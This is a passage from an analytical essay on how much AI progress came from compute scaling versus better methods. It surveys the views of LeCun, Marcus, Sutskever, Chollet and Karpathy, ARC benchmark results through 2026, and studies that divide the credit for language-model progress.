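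LeCun's argument is strongest for machines that have to act in the physical world. According to French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE*, he said at a 2026 conference that language models could write code and pass the bar exam but were "completely useless, essentially" on signals from video or industrial sensors. He pointed out that there were still no household robots and no cars that could drive themselves everywhere. Hinton partly agrees. In Digital Watch's *Keynote interview with Geoffrey Hinton (remote) and Nicholas Thompson (in-person)*, he said that AI lagged furthest behind people in physical manipulation but was improving quickly at it.

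LeCun has said less about how much past progress came from compute, but he blames his ten lost years on the wrong architecture rather than too little computing power. He said in April 2026 that within five years researchers might "at the very best" be convinced they were on a good path to human-level intelligence. A human-level system before April 2031 would prove him wrong.

### Marcus and the wall

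Marcus accepted part of the attribution claim in 2018, writing that deep learning had become practical partly because of more computing power and data. He allowed that with infinite amounts of both "there might be little need for any other technique". But data are never infinite, and he argued that networks do well only on cases similar to their training data. He concluded that deep learning "may well be approaching a wall" and would need other techniques to reach AGI.

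He had good evidence from the systems of the time. A program that could play Breakout, a game of knocking out bricks with a ball and paddle, failed when researchers changed the height of the paddle. When other researchers added a distracting sentence to reading passages, the average score of sixteen question-answering models fell from 75 per cent to 36 per cent. People, by contrast, can learn a new concept from a definition. Someone who hears that a "schmister" is a sister over 10 and under 21 can immediately tell whether they have one.

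In his 2022 Nautilus article, Marcus applied the argument to language models. He objected that scaling laws describe how well a model predicts words, which is different from comprehension. He added that they are only observed trends, like Moore's law, and might stop holding, or might already have begun to. He cited DeepMind's results on Gopher as part of his evidence that larger models had begun to falter on truthfulness, reasoning and common sense.

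Marcus wanted to combine neural networks with symbol manipulation, which uses explicit rules as ordinary software does. A rule such as x = y + 2 gives the right result for any y, however different from earlier examples. He also cited a 2021 competition to play NetHack, a game that generates a new dungeon each time. A purely symbolic program beat the best deep-learning entries by three to one.

Models soon overcame several of the limits Marcus described. GPT-3 could already use an invented word in a sentence after seeing its definition, which is close to the schmister test. Later in the month Marcus's article appeared, Chinchilla showed that Gopher was a poor guide to the limits of scaling. GPT-4 followed a year later, and Bengio attributed its progress on reasoning to compute and data.

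In a May post, Marcus (2026) replied that many people misremember the article or never read it. He said he had argued in it that just scaling language models would not lead to AGI and that developers would need symbolic tools. He said the article was not about AI's upper limits, and he considers it "100% correct". His main example is Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. In *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*, he points to a 3,167-line file in its leaked source code, which he says does pattern matching in the style of classical symbolic AI.

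Marcus is right that the article called for hybrids, and developers now give language models code interpreters and other exact tools. But he also wrote that deep learning was "perhaps already approaching a point of diminishing returns", and that prediction has held up poorly. "Hybrid" also covers many different designs. In Claude Code, a language model decides what to do and ordinary software carries out its commands. A mathematician uses a calculator in a similar way, and the calculator doesn't supply the understanding. Marcus counts AlphaGo as a hybrid because it searches a tree of possible moves, while Sutton counts it as a victory for general methods. Both descriptions are accurate, so AlphaGo's success can't settle the disagreement.

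### Bets and moving standards

Marcus has been unusually willing to say what would count as AGI. At the end of May 2022 he offered Elon Musk a $100,000 bet against AGI by 2029, and within days other people raised the stake to $500,000. Wadhwa and Marcus (2022), in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you’re wrong*, set out five tests, of which an AI had to pass at least three:

- explain what is happening in a film
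- answer questions about a novel reliably
- work as a competent cook in an unfamiliar kitchen
- write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description
- turn arbitrary mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check

Musk had not responded when they published.

In December 2024, Marcus agreed on a similar bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. They dropped the cooking task and added harder ones, such as writing a Pulitzer-calibre book and making a Nobel-calibre discovery. If AI can do eight of the ten tasks by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to charity, and if not, Brundage will give $20,000.

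AI looks close to passing the proof test, which is in both bets. Cook (2026) writes in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* that producing proofs a computer could check was "excruciatingly tedious" until very recently. In September 2026 an OpenAI system found a proof that settled a famous problem about the equations of fluid flow. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents both a written proof and a version in the language of the proof checker Lean. Cook notes that several other conjectures people recently settled with AI also have Lean proofs. The later bet also requires breadth, with a proposed standard of 20 successes on 20 papers from different areas of mathematics. The results of the film, novel and code tests will depend on how strictly the judges interpret words like "reliably".

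By his own count, Marcus has done well on near-term forecasts. In his predictions for 2026, he scored sixteen of his seventeen high-confidence predictions for 2025 as correct, including that no system would manage more than four of the ten tasks. He had also said that AGI would not arrive in 2025, when Musk expected AI smarter than any single person. He then predicted that AGI would not arrive in 2026 or 2027 either, and that household robots would remain mostly demonstrations.

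Marcus has conceded some points. In *Checking the math behind OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest headlines*, he called an OpenAI result on a problem posed by mathematician Paul Erdős "clearly impressive", though he advised scepticism. In November 2026, he admitted in *The great Generative AI unraveling* (Marcus, 2026) that he hadn't got everything right, but the error he named was financial. AI companies had kept their high valuations much longer than he expected. He still considered the models unreliable and poor at following instructions.

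Aaronson (2026), a theoretical computer scientist, complains in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* of a "neverending shell game" in which, each time AI does something dramatic, some people say that nobody ever doubted it would and name a new task that would change their minds. He recalls that twenty years ago even his most sceptical colleagues would have thought it time to panic if AI solved a Millennium Prize problem.

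The complaint partly fits Marcus. In 2022, passing three of the five tests was enough for AGI. In mid-2026, in *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis*, he endorsed a much stricter definition from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. It requires AI to do everything human minds can, including inventing theories like general relativity and new genres of art, and to match the physical skill of elite athletes. Marcus said that AGI by this definition would not arrive this decade. A system could pass the 2022 tests and still fall far short of this standard. Marcus does have some defence. *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, which he wrote with Quattrociocchi and Capraro in reply to claims that AGI had already arrived, argues that the term originally meant flexible competence in unfamiliar situations and that other people weakened it. His bet with Brundage also has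 a fixed deadline and a panel of judges, so he can lose it whatever definition he now prefers.

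## 2024 and 2025: whether pretraining had run out

In November 2024, The Information reported that OpenAI's next large language model, code-named Orion, improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Bloomberg followed with similar reports about Google and Anthropic. Ilya Sutskever, a co-creator of AlexNet and co-founder of OpenAI, told Reuters that the gains from larger pretraining runs had levelled off.

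Many readers took this to mean that scaling was over. But OpenAI had released an early version of o1 in September, and its successor, o3, was weeks away. The o1 model improved as more compute was used for reinforcement learning and for long reasoning.

### One internet

In a December 2024 talk at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, Sutskever said that very large networks trained on huge datasets had driven "all the progress that we see today", according to the transcript in *Pre training Is Dead*. This is about the strongest version of the claim that scaling drove AI progress. He then said that "pre-training as we know it will unquestionably end", because compute keeps growing while "we have but one internet". The Decoder reported that he called this limit "peak data" and compared training data to fossil fuels. Computing's *Genuinely intelligent AI will be unpredictable, warns former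 OpenAI chief scientist* adds that he expected agents and synthetic data to come next.

In June 2024 Epoch AI estimated the usable stock of public text written by people at about 300 trillion tokens, with a range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. The estimate leaves out text too poor to train on and allows for training on good text more than once. Epoch AI expected developers to use up the stock between 2026 and 2032.

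We can convert this stock into compute. At Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, a model trained on 300 trillion tokens would have 15 trillion parameters and would need

C = 6 × (15 × 10¹²) × (300 × 10¹²) = 2.7 × 10²⁸ FLOP.

That is about 50 times the compute of Grok 4. If training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, developers will reach this limit around the start of 2028. With only 100 trillion tokens, the limit would be a ninth as high, and they would have reached it in 2026.

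Meta trained Llama 3, released in 2024, on 15 trillion tokens, a twentieth of Epoch AI's central estimate of the available text. Sutskever was right that the supply of text hardly grows, but the large models of 2024 probably had not used most of it. Developers may still have been short of good text, since they use the best sources first.

### The hardware explanation

Progress may also have seemed to slow because developers had stopped releasing models with much more pretraining. For about a year and a half after GPT-4, they mostly used better methods to make models of similar ability cheaper, so the public had almost no evidence of what larger pretraining runs could do.

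Hardware was one reason. To write each token, chips must read all the parameters in use from memory. Developers split a very large model across many chips, and it runs well only if those chips exchange data quickly. Nvidia's usual servers linked eight chips closely, while the Blackwell systems that arrived in quantity in 2025 linked 72. Before then, a company could train a much larger model but would have struggled to serve it cheaply to millions of people. OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025 at a very high price and without the reasoning training that its newer models had.

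The comparison in the press was also somewhat unfair, because GPT-4 had probably used 60 to 70 times as much training compute as GPT-3, while Orion used perhaps ten times as much as GPT-4. Under the corrected Chinchilla formula, the first increase closes slightly more than half of the gap between the model's loss and the lowest achievable loss, and the second closes about a third of what remains. The formula therefore predicted a smaller improvement for Orion, which would disappoint anyone expecting another jump like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

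On this account, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, both released in November 2025, were the first models to combine much more pretraining than GPT-4 with up-to-date reinforcement learning. They may have used 8 to 15 times GPT-4's pretraining compute, though neither company has published a figure. By the same reasoning, models built between 2028 and 2030 could use about 900 times as much as GPT-4.

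The hardware explanation fits the timing better than a shortage of text does, and the faster fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss in 2026 also supports it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch statement for a model released that September, still lists large investments in pretraining among the reasons for the model's abilities. None of this refutes Sutskever's longer-term point, because faster chips don't produce more human text, and a 900-fold increase in compute requires about 30 times as much data at Chinchilla's ratio.

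### How reasoning models use compute

OpenAI trained o1 with reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics problems with known answers or programming tasks with tests. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, described the usual procedure to Patel in *AGI is still a decade away*. A language model makes, say, a hundred attempts at a problem. If three reach the right answer, training makes every token in those three more likely. Over many problems, the model learns to work for longer, check its steps and go back when something fails, because attempts that do this succeed more often.

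Reinforcement learning takes a lot of compute for what the model learns. In pretraining, every token of text provides a correction. In reinforcement learning, if three attempts in a hundred succeed, the result of each attempt provides only about 0.2 bits of information on average, even if the attempt ran to thousands of tokens. Karpathy called this "sucking supervision through a straw". Training also rewards the wrong turns in a successful attempt along with the useful steps. He considered the method terrible, but thought the earlier method of imitating people was much worse.

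OpenAI published a graph in which o1's accuracy on a mathematics exam rose by roughly the same amount each time training compute was multiplied by the same factor. A second graph showed a similar pattern for the compute used when answering questions. The training graph had no amounts on its compute axis, but DeepSeek, a Chinese company, published a clearer case in January 2025. It trained a model called R1-Zero by applying reinforcement learning to a pretrained model, and accuracy on the same exam rose from 15.6 to 71.0 per cent during this training. Pretraining was already complete, so it could not have caused the rise.

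OpenAI said it used about ten times as much compute for o3 as for o1, both in reinforcement learning and in reasoning. The version of o3 it released in April 2025 scored 91.6 per cent on the exam with one attempt per problem, against 74.3 per cent for o1. OpenAI changed other things between the two models, so compute may not explain the whole difference.

Results with different amounts of inference compute are easier to interpret because the model stays the same. The table includes AIME, the exam just mentioned, which is a qualifying round for the American mathematics olympiad, and ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles.

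| Model and test | Attempts per problem | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, AIME 2024 | 1 | 12% |
| o1, AIME 2024 | 1 | 74% |
| o1, AIME 2024 | 64, most common answer | 83% |
| o1, AIME 2024 | 1,000, ranked by a learned scorer | 93% |
| o3, ARC-AGI-1 | 6 | 75.7% |
| o3, ARC-AGI-1 | 1,024 | 87.5% |

More compute helped every time, but with steeply diminishing returns. Using about 172 times as much compute roughly halved o3's error rate on ARC-AGI-1, from 24.3 to 12.5 per cent. In pretraining, halving the gap between the loss and its floor takes about 50 times as much compute. Error rate and loss are different quantities, and two o3 results are too few to establish a law, but inference compute clearly has diminishing returns too. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, scores also typically level off as thinking time increases.

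### Scaling, or a new idea

When OpenAI released o3, it said that more compute improved performance in reinforcement learning, just as it had in pretraining its GPT models. But Sutskever told Patel in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, "I wouldn't even call it scaling." He had read that companies now used more compute for reinforcement learning than for pretraining. Because a model learns so little from each attempt, he thought they should look for a more productive way to use that compute.

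Results on ARC-AGI-1 suggest that more pretraining compute could not have replaced the new method. GPT-3 scored 0 per cent in 2020 and GPT-4o scored 5 per cent in 2024, and models that answered without reasoning still did poorly in early 2026. Nearly all the improvement on this test, as measured by compute-equivalent gain, would therefore be due to the new method.

But the new method would not have worked without earlier scaling. Karpathy had tried something similar years before at OpenAI, in a project called Universe, where an agent operated web pages with a keyboard and mouse. It pressed keys more or less at random and almost never earned a reward, so it had almost nothing to learn from. He now thinks the project came far too early, because an agent first needs the representations a network acquires in pretraining. Reinforcement learning was decades old by 2024, but it became useful for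 reasoning once a large pretrained model could solve a hard problem at least occasionally.

A new combination of ideas seems to have made scaling useful again. This counts against the claim that larger pretraining runs alone would produce general intelligence, but not against Amodei's broader hypothesis, which was never only about language models or pretraining.

### Chollet's definition of intelligence

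François Chollet, who created the programming library Keras, had argued since 2019 that AI researchers were wrong to measure skill at particular tasks, because developers can raise that skill with enough training data. He defined intelligence as how efficiently a system learns new skills, given what it already knows and how much experience it gets. The Decoder reports that he compares skill to driving on an existing road network and intelligence to building roads to new places. By his definition, a model could become much more skilled as it grew without becoming more intelligent.

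He designed his test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), to separate the two. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and in each pair an unstated rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver must work out the rule and apply it to another grid. The puzzles require only basic ideas such as objects, counting and symmetry, and each uses a different rule, so memorising old puzzles should help little. Two people who tried the first version's private puzzles scored 97 and 98 per cent, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026).

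Chollet credits the deep-learning breakthroughs of the 2010s largely to falling computing costs, The Decoder reports, but he rejects the idea that scaling compute alone is enough to reach general intelligence. In June 2024 he said that "OpenAI basically set back progress to AGI by five to 10 years", in the wording Afifi-Sabet gives in *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*. His reasons were that OpenAI had led the major laboratories to stop publishing their best research, and that the excitement over language models had drawn money and people away from other approaches.

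Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI, later made similar observations. He told Patel that scaling had "sucked out all the air in the room" and left more companies than ideas. When Patel asked how models might learn as well as people do, he replied that circumstances made it hard to discuss his ideas. That reply supports Chollet's point about secrecy, but not his figure of five to ten years, which depends on what researchers would have discovered otherwise. Secrecy did not hold back reasoning models for long, since DeepSeek published a recipe for one four months after o1 appeared.

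In the same 2024 interview, Patel asked why the best language models would not master ARC within a year. Chollet said experiments would settle the question, but he doubted that scaling would lead them to master it. OpenAI announced o3's scores six months later.

Chollet changed his assessment at once. He called the result a "surprising and important step-function increase in AI capabilities" (quoted in Willison 2024) and said people would have to update all their intuitions about AI for o3. He also noted that OpenAI had trained the system on ARC's public training puzzles. In January 2025 he explained that passing ARC-AGI-1 showed some ability to adapt to unfamiliar problems, but was little evidence of how intelligent a system was or how close it was to human intelligence.

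His earlier position was partly right. Larger models like GPT-4 would not have solved his puzzles, as he had said. But he had also called language models a dead end, and o3 was a language model with more training and more computation for each answer.

### The later ARC tests

Chollet and his colleagues at the ARC Prize Foundation released a harder version, ARC-AGI-2, in March 2025. Its puzzles require the solver to combine several rules. Each puzzle was solved by at least two members of the public without training, while The Decoder reported scores of 0 per cent for GPT-4.5 and 1 to 2 per cent for o3. That year's competition limited the compute that entrants could use, and the best score among 1,455 teams was 24 per cent.

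ARC-AGI-3, from spring 2026, replaces the grids with small turn-based games that have no instructions. A player has to explore, work out the goal and reach it. Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives* reported that the best models scored below 1 per cent, and that Chollet said any rapid rise in scores would be real progress towards AGI.

The rise was very rapid. These scores are from ARC Prize's *Results*, as of late November 2026:

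| Model | Date listed | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 9 July 2026 | 97.5% | 92.5% | 7.78% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 24 July 2026 | 97.5% | 90.4% | 30.16% |
| GPT-6 | 2 September 2026 | 98.5% | 95.0% | 99.95% |
| Inkling 2 Small | 5 November 2026 | 96.5% | 81.7% | 2.55% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 9 November 2026 | 98.5% | 93.8% | 97.72% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 10 November 2026 | 98.5% | 94.2% | 99.09% |
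| GPT-6.2 | 17 November 2026 | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100.00% |

The jump from 7.78 to 99.95 per cent overstates how much the model improved. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains that the two scores came from different harnesses, the software that connects a model to the test and manages the model's memory. With the standard harness, GPT-6 Astra, the strongest version of GPT-6, scored 62.7 per cent, which is still about eight times GPT-5.6's score from less than two months earlier.

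ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* also shows that better memory improved the model's score more than additional reasoning did. In the standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it chooses to write down. Its score rose from 17.5 per cent at the low reasoning setting to 62.7 per cent at the maximum, although it scored 35.2 per cent with no reasoning. The other harness preserves the model's earlier reasoning between turns and condenses long histories. With it, Astra scored between 96.7 and 99.9 per cent at every setting, including no reasoning. On games that Astra solved in both harnesses, it used 49 per cent fewer tokens with this one, which saved compute.

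Chollet's definition concerns efficiency, so the comparison with people matters more than the score. ARC Prize had tested about 500 members of the public and recorded the median number of actions that successful players needed on each level. With the better harness, Astra used fewer actions than that median on 96 per cent of levels. ARC Prize said it had expected efficiency to keep separating people from AI. But the count covers only actions inside the game. Chollet's original definition also counts experience gained before the test, and Astra had trained on far more text and practice problems than anyone could get through in a lifetime.

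According to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested that people might look back on this model as the arrival of AGI. ARC Prize disagreed. It defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can, and it pointed out that its games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the world. It had already said at the launch that a perfect score would not prove AGI.

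Low scores on a new ARC test are weaker evidence than they seem, because its designers pick tasks that current models fail. How long each test stays difficult is more informative. ARC-AGI-1 stayed difficult for about five years, ARC-AGI-2 for little more than one, and ARC-AGI-3 for about half a year.

### Sutskever's age of research

Sutskever left OpenAI in 2024 and founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI). In the November 2025 interview with Patel, he said researchers had tried many ideas from 2012 to 2020, then spent roughly 2020 to 2025 scaling a recipe they knew would work. He said companies liked scaling because it was a low-risk way to invest. Now that computers were so big and text was running out, he thought the field was returning to research, "just with big computers".

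Sutskever's periods describe researchers' aims better than they describe growth in compute. By OpenAI's count, the largest training runs grew faster during his "age of research" than during his "age of scaling".

His most testable statement was that he did not believe a hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything, though it would certainly make a difference. If training compute grows fivefold a year, it will have risen a hundredfold by about the end of 2028. He also said that current methods would "go some distance and then peter out". Three days after the interview came out, he clarified that scaling would keep bringing improvements and would not stall, but that "something important" would still be missing, as The Decoder's *Ilya Sutskever says a new learning paradigm is necessary* (2025) reports.

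He thought the missing part was generalisation, the ability to apply what one has learned to new situations. He gave the example of a model that introduces a second bug while fixing the first, then brings back the first while fixing the second. He compared current models to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique, and said that a second student who does nearly as well after 100 hours will probably have the better career. He suspected that developers make generalisation worse when they choose practice problems that resemble the tests they want models to do well on.

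Evolution may explain part of people's advantage. Sutskever accepted this for vision and movement, which our ancestors needed for hundreds of millions of years. But people also learn mathematics and programming well, and evolution hasn't had time to prepare us for those. He concluded that people have a better learning algorithm. He allowed that neurons might do more computation than researchers think, which would make things harder. In that case, part of what is missing could be compute.

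He suggested that a better value function, like the one in Go programs, might help. A chess player who loses a piece knows immediately that something went wrong, whereas a reasoning model may take thousands of steps before it gets any feedback. He thought that emotions might act as a value function in people, and described a man who lost his emotions after brain damage and then took hours to choose his socks. But he said a value function would only make training more efficient, so it would not solve the deeper problem.

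Patel pressed him on whether new ideas need large computers. Sutskever answered that AlexNet used two graphics processors and that no experiment in the transformer paper used more than 64. Patel replied that people came to trust the transformer because it kept working at larger and larger scales, and Sutskever agreed. A small company may therefore find the next such idea but struggle to tell it from ideas that fail at larger scales. Sutskever has a stake in this question, because SSI had raised $3 billion in total, while outside estimates put OpenAI's spending on experiments at $5 to 6 billion a year.

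He expected a system that learns as well as a person to arrive in 5 to 20 years, between 2030 and 2045. He imagined something like an eager and brilliant 15-year-old who could go and learn to be a doctor or a programmer, not a finished mind that can already do every job. By that last standard, he said, "a human being is not an AGI", because people lack most knowledge and learn at work. GPT-6 Astra's results on unfamiliar games are some evidence that models were closing the gap with human learning within a year, at least in small worlds with fixed rules.

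### Karpathy's decade

A month before Sutskever's interview, Karpathy told Patel that AGI was about a decade away. Fortune (2025) reported this as "at least a decade" and called it sobering. Karpathy, however, thought the remaining problems were hard but solvable. His standard was an AI that a company would hire instead of an intern. He said models fell short because they were not intelligent enough, could not handle enough kinds of input, could not use a computer properly and did not keep learning.

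He explained the last of these by comparing it to human memory. A model has only a hazy recollection of its training data, while the text in its current input works like a person's working memory. By Patel's figures, the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 stores about 0.07 bits in its parameters for each token of training text, but about 320 kilobytes for each token of its current input, some 35 million times as much. When a conversation ends, the model loses that detailed record. Karpathy said that people seem to move some of the day's experience into long-term memory while they sleep, and that language models have no equivalent.

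Karpathy's doubts also came from his own work. He had just written nanochat, about 8,000 lines of code for building a small chatbot, and found that coding agents were little help. They kept trying to replace his unusual design with a standard one. Since AI research largely consists of writing code that nobody has written before, he did not expect models to speed it up as quickly as some forecasters did.

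His ten-year estimate came more from experience than from calculation. He explained that he had watched people make predictions for about 15 years, that the problems seemed hard but manageable, and that "it just feels like a decade to me". The gap in computer use, at least, has narrowed quickly. Less than a year after he spoke, OpenAI described GPT-6 Astra as setting a new standard for using computers and browsers.

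Karpathy, unlike most people in this debate, had also run a small experiment on where progress comes from. He rebuilt a network that LeCun had trained in 1989 to read handwritten digits, then improved it with methods developed over the next 33 years. These methods alone roughly halved its errors. To go further, he needed ten times as much training data, longer training, and techniques to stop the network from memorising its examples. He concluded that data, hardware, software and algorithms all had to improve together, and that their contributions were "surprisingly equal". The result may not apply to language models, because the network was tiny and reading digits is an easy task with little room for improvement.

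## How much of the progress came from compute

Most studies of language models attribute more than half of the progress to compute, but estimates range from a little under half to about nine tenths. The estimates vary mainly because the studies compare different models and hold different factors constant.

### The basic sum

*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) describes an early measurement of a compute-equivalent gain. Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, then at OpenAI, retrained well-known image classifiers and found that matching AlexNet took 44 times less compute than it had in 2012.

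For language models, Ho and colleagues estimate a gain of about 22,000, while training compute rose roughly 10⁷-fold between 2012 and 2023. Effective compute, the product of the two, rose about 2.2 × 10¹¹-fold. On a logarithmic scale, compute contributed 7 factors of ten and methods contributed log₁₀ 22,000 ≈ 4.34, so compute's share is

7 / (7 + 4.34) ≈ 62 per cent.

The result depends on the period and on whose compute we count. Ho and colleagues start in 2014 and use a millionfold rise in compute, which puts compute's share of progress at 58 per cent. Uncertainty about how fast methods improved affects the result more. Their confidence interval for that rate allows a gain of anywhere from about 300-fold to 100 million-fold over ten years. With a millionfold rise in compute, compute's share would be 70 per cent for the smallest gain and 43 per cent for the largest.

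### An estimate from published models

Nobody measured the 22,000-fold gain by retraining old models. Ho and colleagues inferred it from more than 400 language models that they or other researchers had tested on two collections of Wikipedia articles and an older collection called Penn Treebank. For 231 of these models they knew the loss, the publication date, the number of parameters N and the number of training tokens D. They then fitted a version of DeepMind's scaling law in which each parameter and each token becomes more useful as time passes:

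L = A / (N e^(at))^α + B / (D e^(bt))^β,

where t is the time in years, and a and b are the rates at which methods improve the use of parameters and data. Because training compute is 6ND, effective compute grows at the rate a + b even if developers never build a larger model. Ho and colleagues tried about 90 versions of the formula and judged them by how well they predicted models left out of the fit. In the version they preferred, the compute needed for a given loss halves every 8.4 months, with a 95 per cent interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. The 22,000-fold figure comes from continuing such a trend over the whole period. No pair of models in the data shows a gain anywhere near as large.

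They also divided the credit using a Shapley calculation, which game theorists devised to divide a group's winnings among its members. In the formula, the benefit of a larger model depends on how much text it is trained on and how good the methods are, so the separate contributions don't simply add up. The calculation therefore adds the improvements in every possible order and averages each one's contribution.

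Suppose an old model has a perplexity of 100 (perplexity is e raised to the loss, so lower is better). More compute alone would lower it to 60, a better method alone to 80, and both together to 50. If we add compute first, compute accounts for 40 points of the drop and the method for 10. If we add the method first, the method accounts for 20 points and compute for 30. Averaged over the two orders, compute accounts for 35 of the 50 points, or 70 per cent.

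Ho and colleagues did this with four factors: more parameters, more data, better use of parameters, and better use of data. The table combines them into two. A recurrent neural network (RNN) is an older design that processes text one token at a time, and the LSTM is an improved version.

| From | To | Larger models and more data | Better methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| RNN (2012) | LSTM (2016) | 59% | 41% |
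| LSTM (2016) | Transformer (2018) | 79% | 21% |
| Transformer (2018) | GPT-2 (2019) | 95% | 5% |
| Transformer (2018) | Gopher (2021) | 87% | 13% |
| RNN (2012) | GPT-3 | 81% | 19% |

Compute accounted for between about 60 and 95 per cent of the progress in every pair of models in the paper. That range is the paper's best-known result, but part of it follows from the formula, which assumes that methods improve only with time, by a factor of about 2.7 a year. GPT-2 came out about a year after the transformer in the table and was much larger, so the formula had to attribute nearly all the progress between them to compute. The formula also has no term for the network's design, so it attributes only 21 per cent of the progress from LSTMs to transformers to methods, although that may have been the most important change of method in the period.

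When Ho and colleagues added a term for the transformer, they estimated that it was worth a 7.2-fold increase in compute (interval 3.3 to 46), or nearly two years of ordinary progress in methods.

### The problem of selection

The formula also treats every laboratory as having equally good methods at any given time. Parker Whitfill, an economist who studies AI progress, pointed out that this could bias the results, because laboratories may choose how much compute to use based on how good their methods are.

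The bias can go either way. If laboratories with better methods also train larger models, the fit will attribute some of the benefit of those methods to compute and understate progress in methods. If they instead use their better methods to save money by training smaller models, the fit will understate the benefit of compute and overstate progress in methods.

In the 2026 essay for Epoch AI, Ho called the criticism "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" and reported that the true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower. If the halving time were nine times as long, more than six years, methods would have improved only about threefold in a decade, and compute's share of the basic sum would be about 93 per cent. The data on published models cannot rule out this extreme case because better methods and larger computers arrived together, but experiments can separate their effects.

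### Gains that grow with scale

Gundlach and colleagues ran such experiments at small scale and did not find most of the 22,000-fold gain. They took a small modern transformer, replaced its components with older versions one at a time, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss. They tested activation functions (which shape each neuron's output), the way the network represents word order, normalisation (which keeps the numbers inside it in a workable range), learning-rate schedules and optimisers. Most of these changes increased the compute needed by less than a factor of two.

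The gains also overlapped. Multiplying the separate estimates, including the one for the move from an LSTM to a transformer, predicted a 21.7-fold gain in efficiency, but the modern transformer was only 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM. Including generous estimates from other papers for mixture-of-experts designs, better data and better tokenisers brings the total to about 76-fold, which leaves a factor of about 290 unexplained.

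Gundlach and colleagues attribute most of this to the transformer's growing advantage over the LSTM at larger scale. The curves they fitted to the loss above its floor, with C as training compute, are

39.7 / C^0.067 for the LSTM, and 74.9 / C^0.089 for a transformer built in the style of 2017.

We can use these curves to work out a compute-equivalent gain:

1. A transformer trained with 10¹⁶ FLOP has a loss 2.82 above the floor.
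2. Setting 39.7 / C^0.067 equal to 2.82 gives C ≈ 1.4 × 10¹⁷, so an LSTM needs about 14 times as much compute.
3. A transformer trained with 10²² FLOP has a loss 0.82 above the floor.
4. To match it, an LSTM would need about 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or 1,300 times as much.

Each tenfold increase in compute roughly doubles the transformer's advantage.

The switch from Kaplan's recipe to Chinchilla's also brings larger gains at larger scales, because the older recipe's imbalance between parameters and text gets worse as models grow. The researchers estimate a total gain of 3,360-fold for a run of 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, which they take as typical of a notable model in 2023. The move from LSTMs to transformers accounts for a factor of 352, Chinchilla's recipe for 3.7, and everything else for 2.6. The first two changes, whose gains depend on scale, make up 88 per cent of the total when measured logarithmically.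 At 10¹⁶ FLOP the total gain may be only about 20-fold, less than chips would have gained in ten years of Moore's law.

This makes it hard to separate the contribution of compute from that of algorithms. Suppose a developer goes from an LSTM trained with 10¹⁶ FLOP to a transformer trained with 10²² FLOP. Measured by the compute an LSTM would need to match it, the improvement is 9.1 factors of ten. If the developer scales up first and then changes the design, compute accounts for 6 of them, or 66 per cent. If the developer changes the design first, the transformer accounts for only 1.1 and compute for the other 8, or 87 per cent. A Shapley calculation gives compute 77 per cent, but that is a convention for dividing the overlap and doesn't show how much each really contributed.

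The rate of progress also depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of increasingly large mixture-of-experts transformers. Their efficiency advantage over LSTMs grows by 63 per cent a year, while their advantage over ordinary transformers stays at about twofold.

The main weakness of these results is that they extrapolate far beyond the experiments. The largest transformer had 29 million parameters, and the researchers extended the curves by about five orders of magnitude in compute to reach 2023. When they made the difference between the two exponents 25 per cent larger or smaller, holding the loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP at its measured value, the total gain ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. Researchers have also spent much more effort learning how to scale transformers than LSTMs, and a better-tuned LSTM might narrow the gap. Still, the two scale-dependent changes supplied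 most of the gain in every version of the test.

### Did compute decide which methods researchers looked for?

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) accept that methods have favoured large scale, but suggest this may be because laboratories expected to have more compute every year and looked for methods that would work well on larger computers. If so, the pattern doesn't show that algorithms would have improved very little had computers stopped growing.

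On this account, researchers would have invented different methods if compute had stayed fixed, perhaps ones that get more out of small models. Gundlach's experiments cannot show how well those methods would have worked, because the experiments test only existing ones.

Some evidence suggests that better methods can greatly reduce the training needed to reach a fixed level of performance. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the training needed to match GPT-2's loss fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. Because the target stayed the same, the growth of the largest training runs does not directly explain the fall, though it may explain some of it indirectly, since laboratories needed compute to discover the improvements. GPT-2 had about 50 times as many parameters as the largest transformer in Gundlach's experiments, so this estimate may not conflict with Gundlach's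 results.

### Compute at the frontier

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, asked how much of the difference between models comes from methods that particular companies keep to themselves. They collected 809 models from between October 2022 and March 2025, with each one's training compute and its score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam questions. They then fitted the equation

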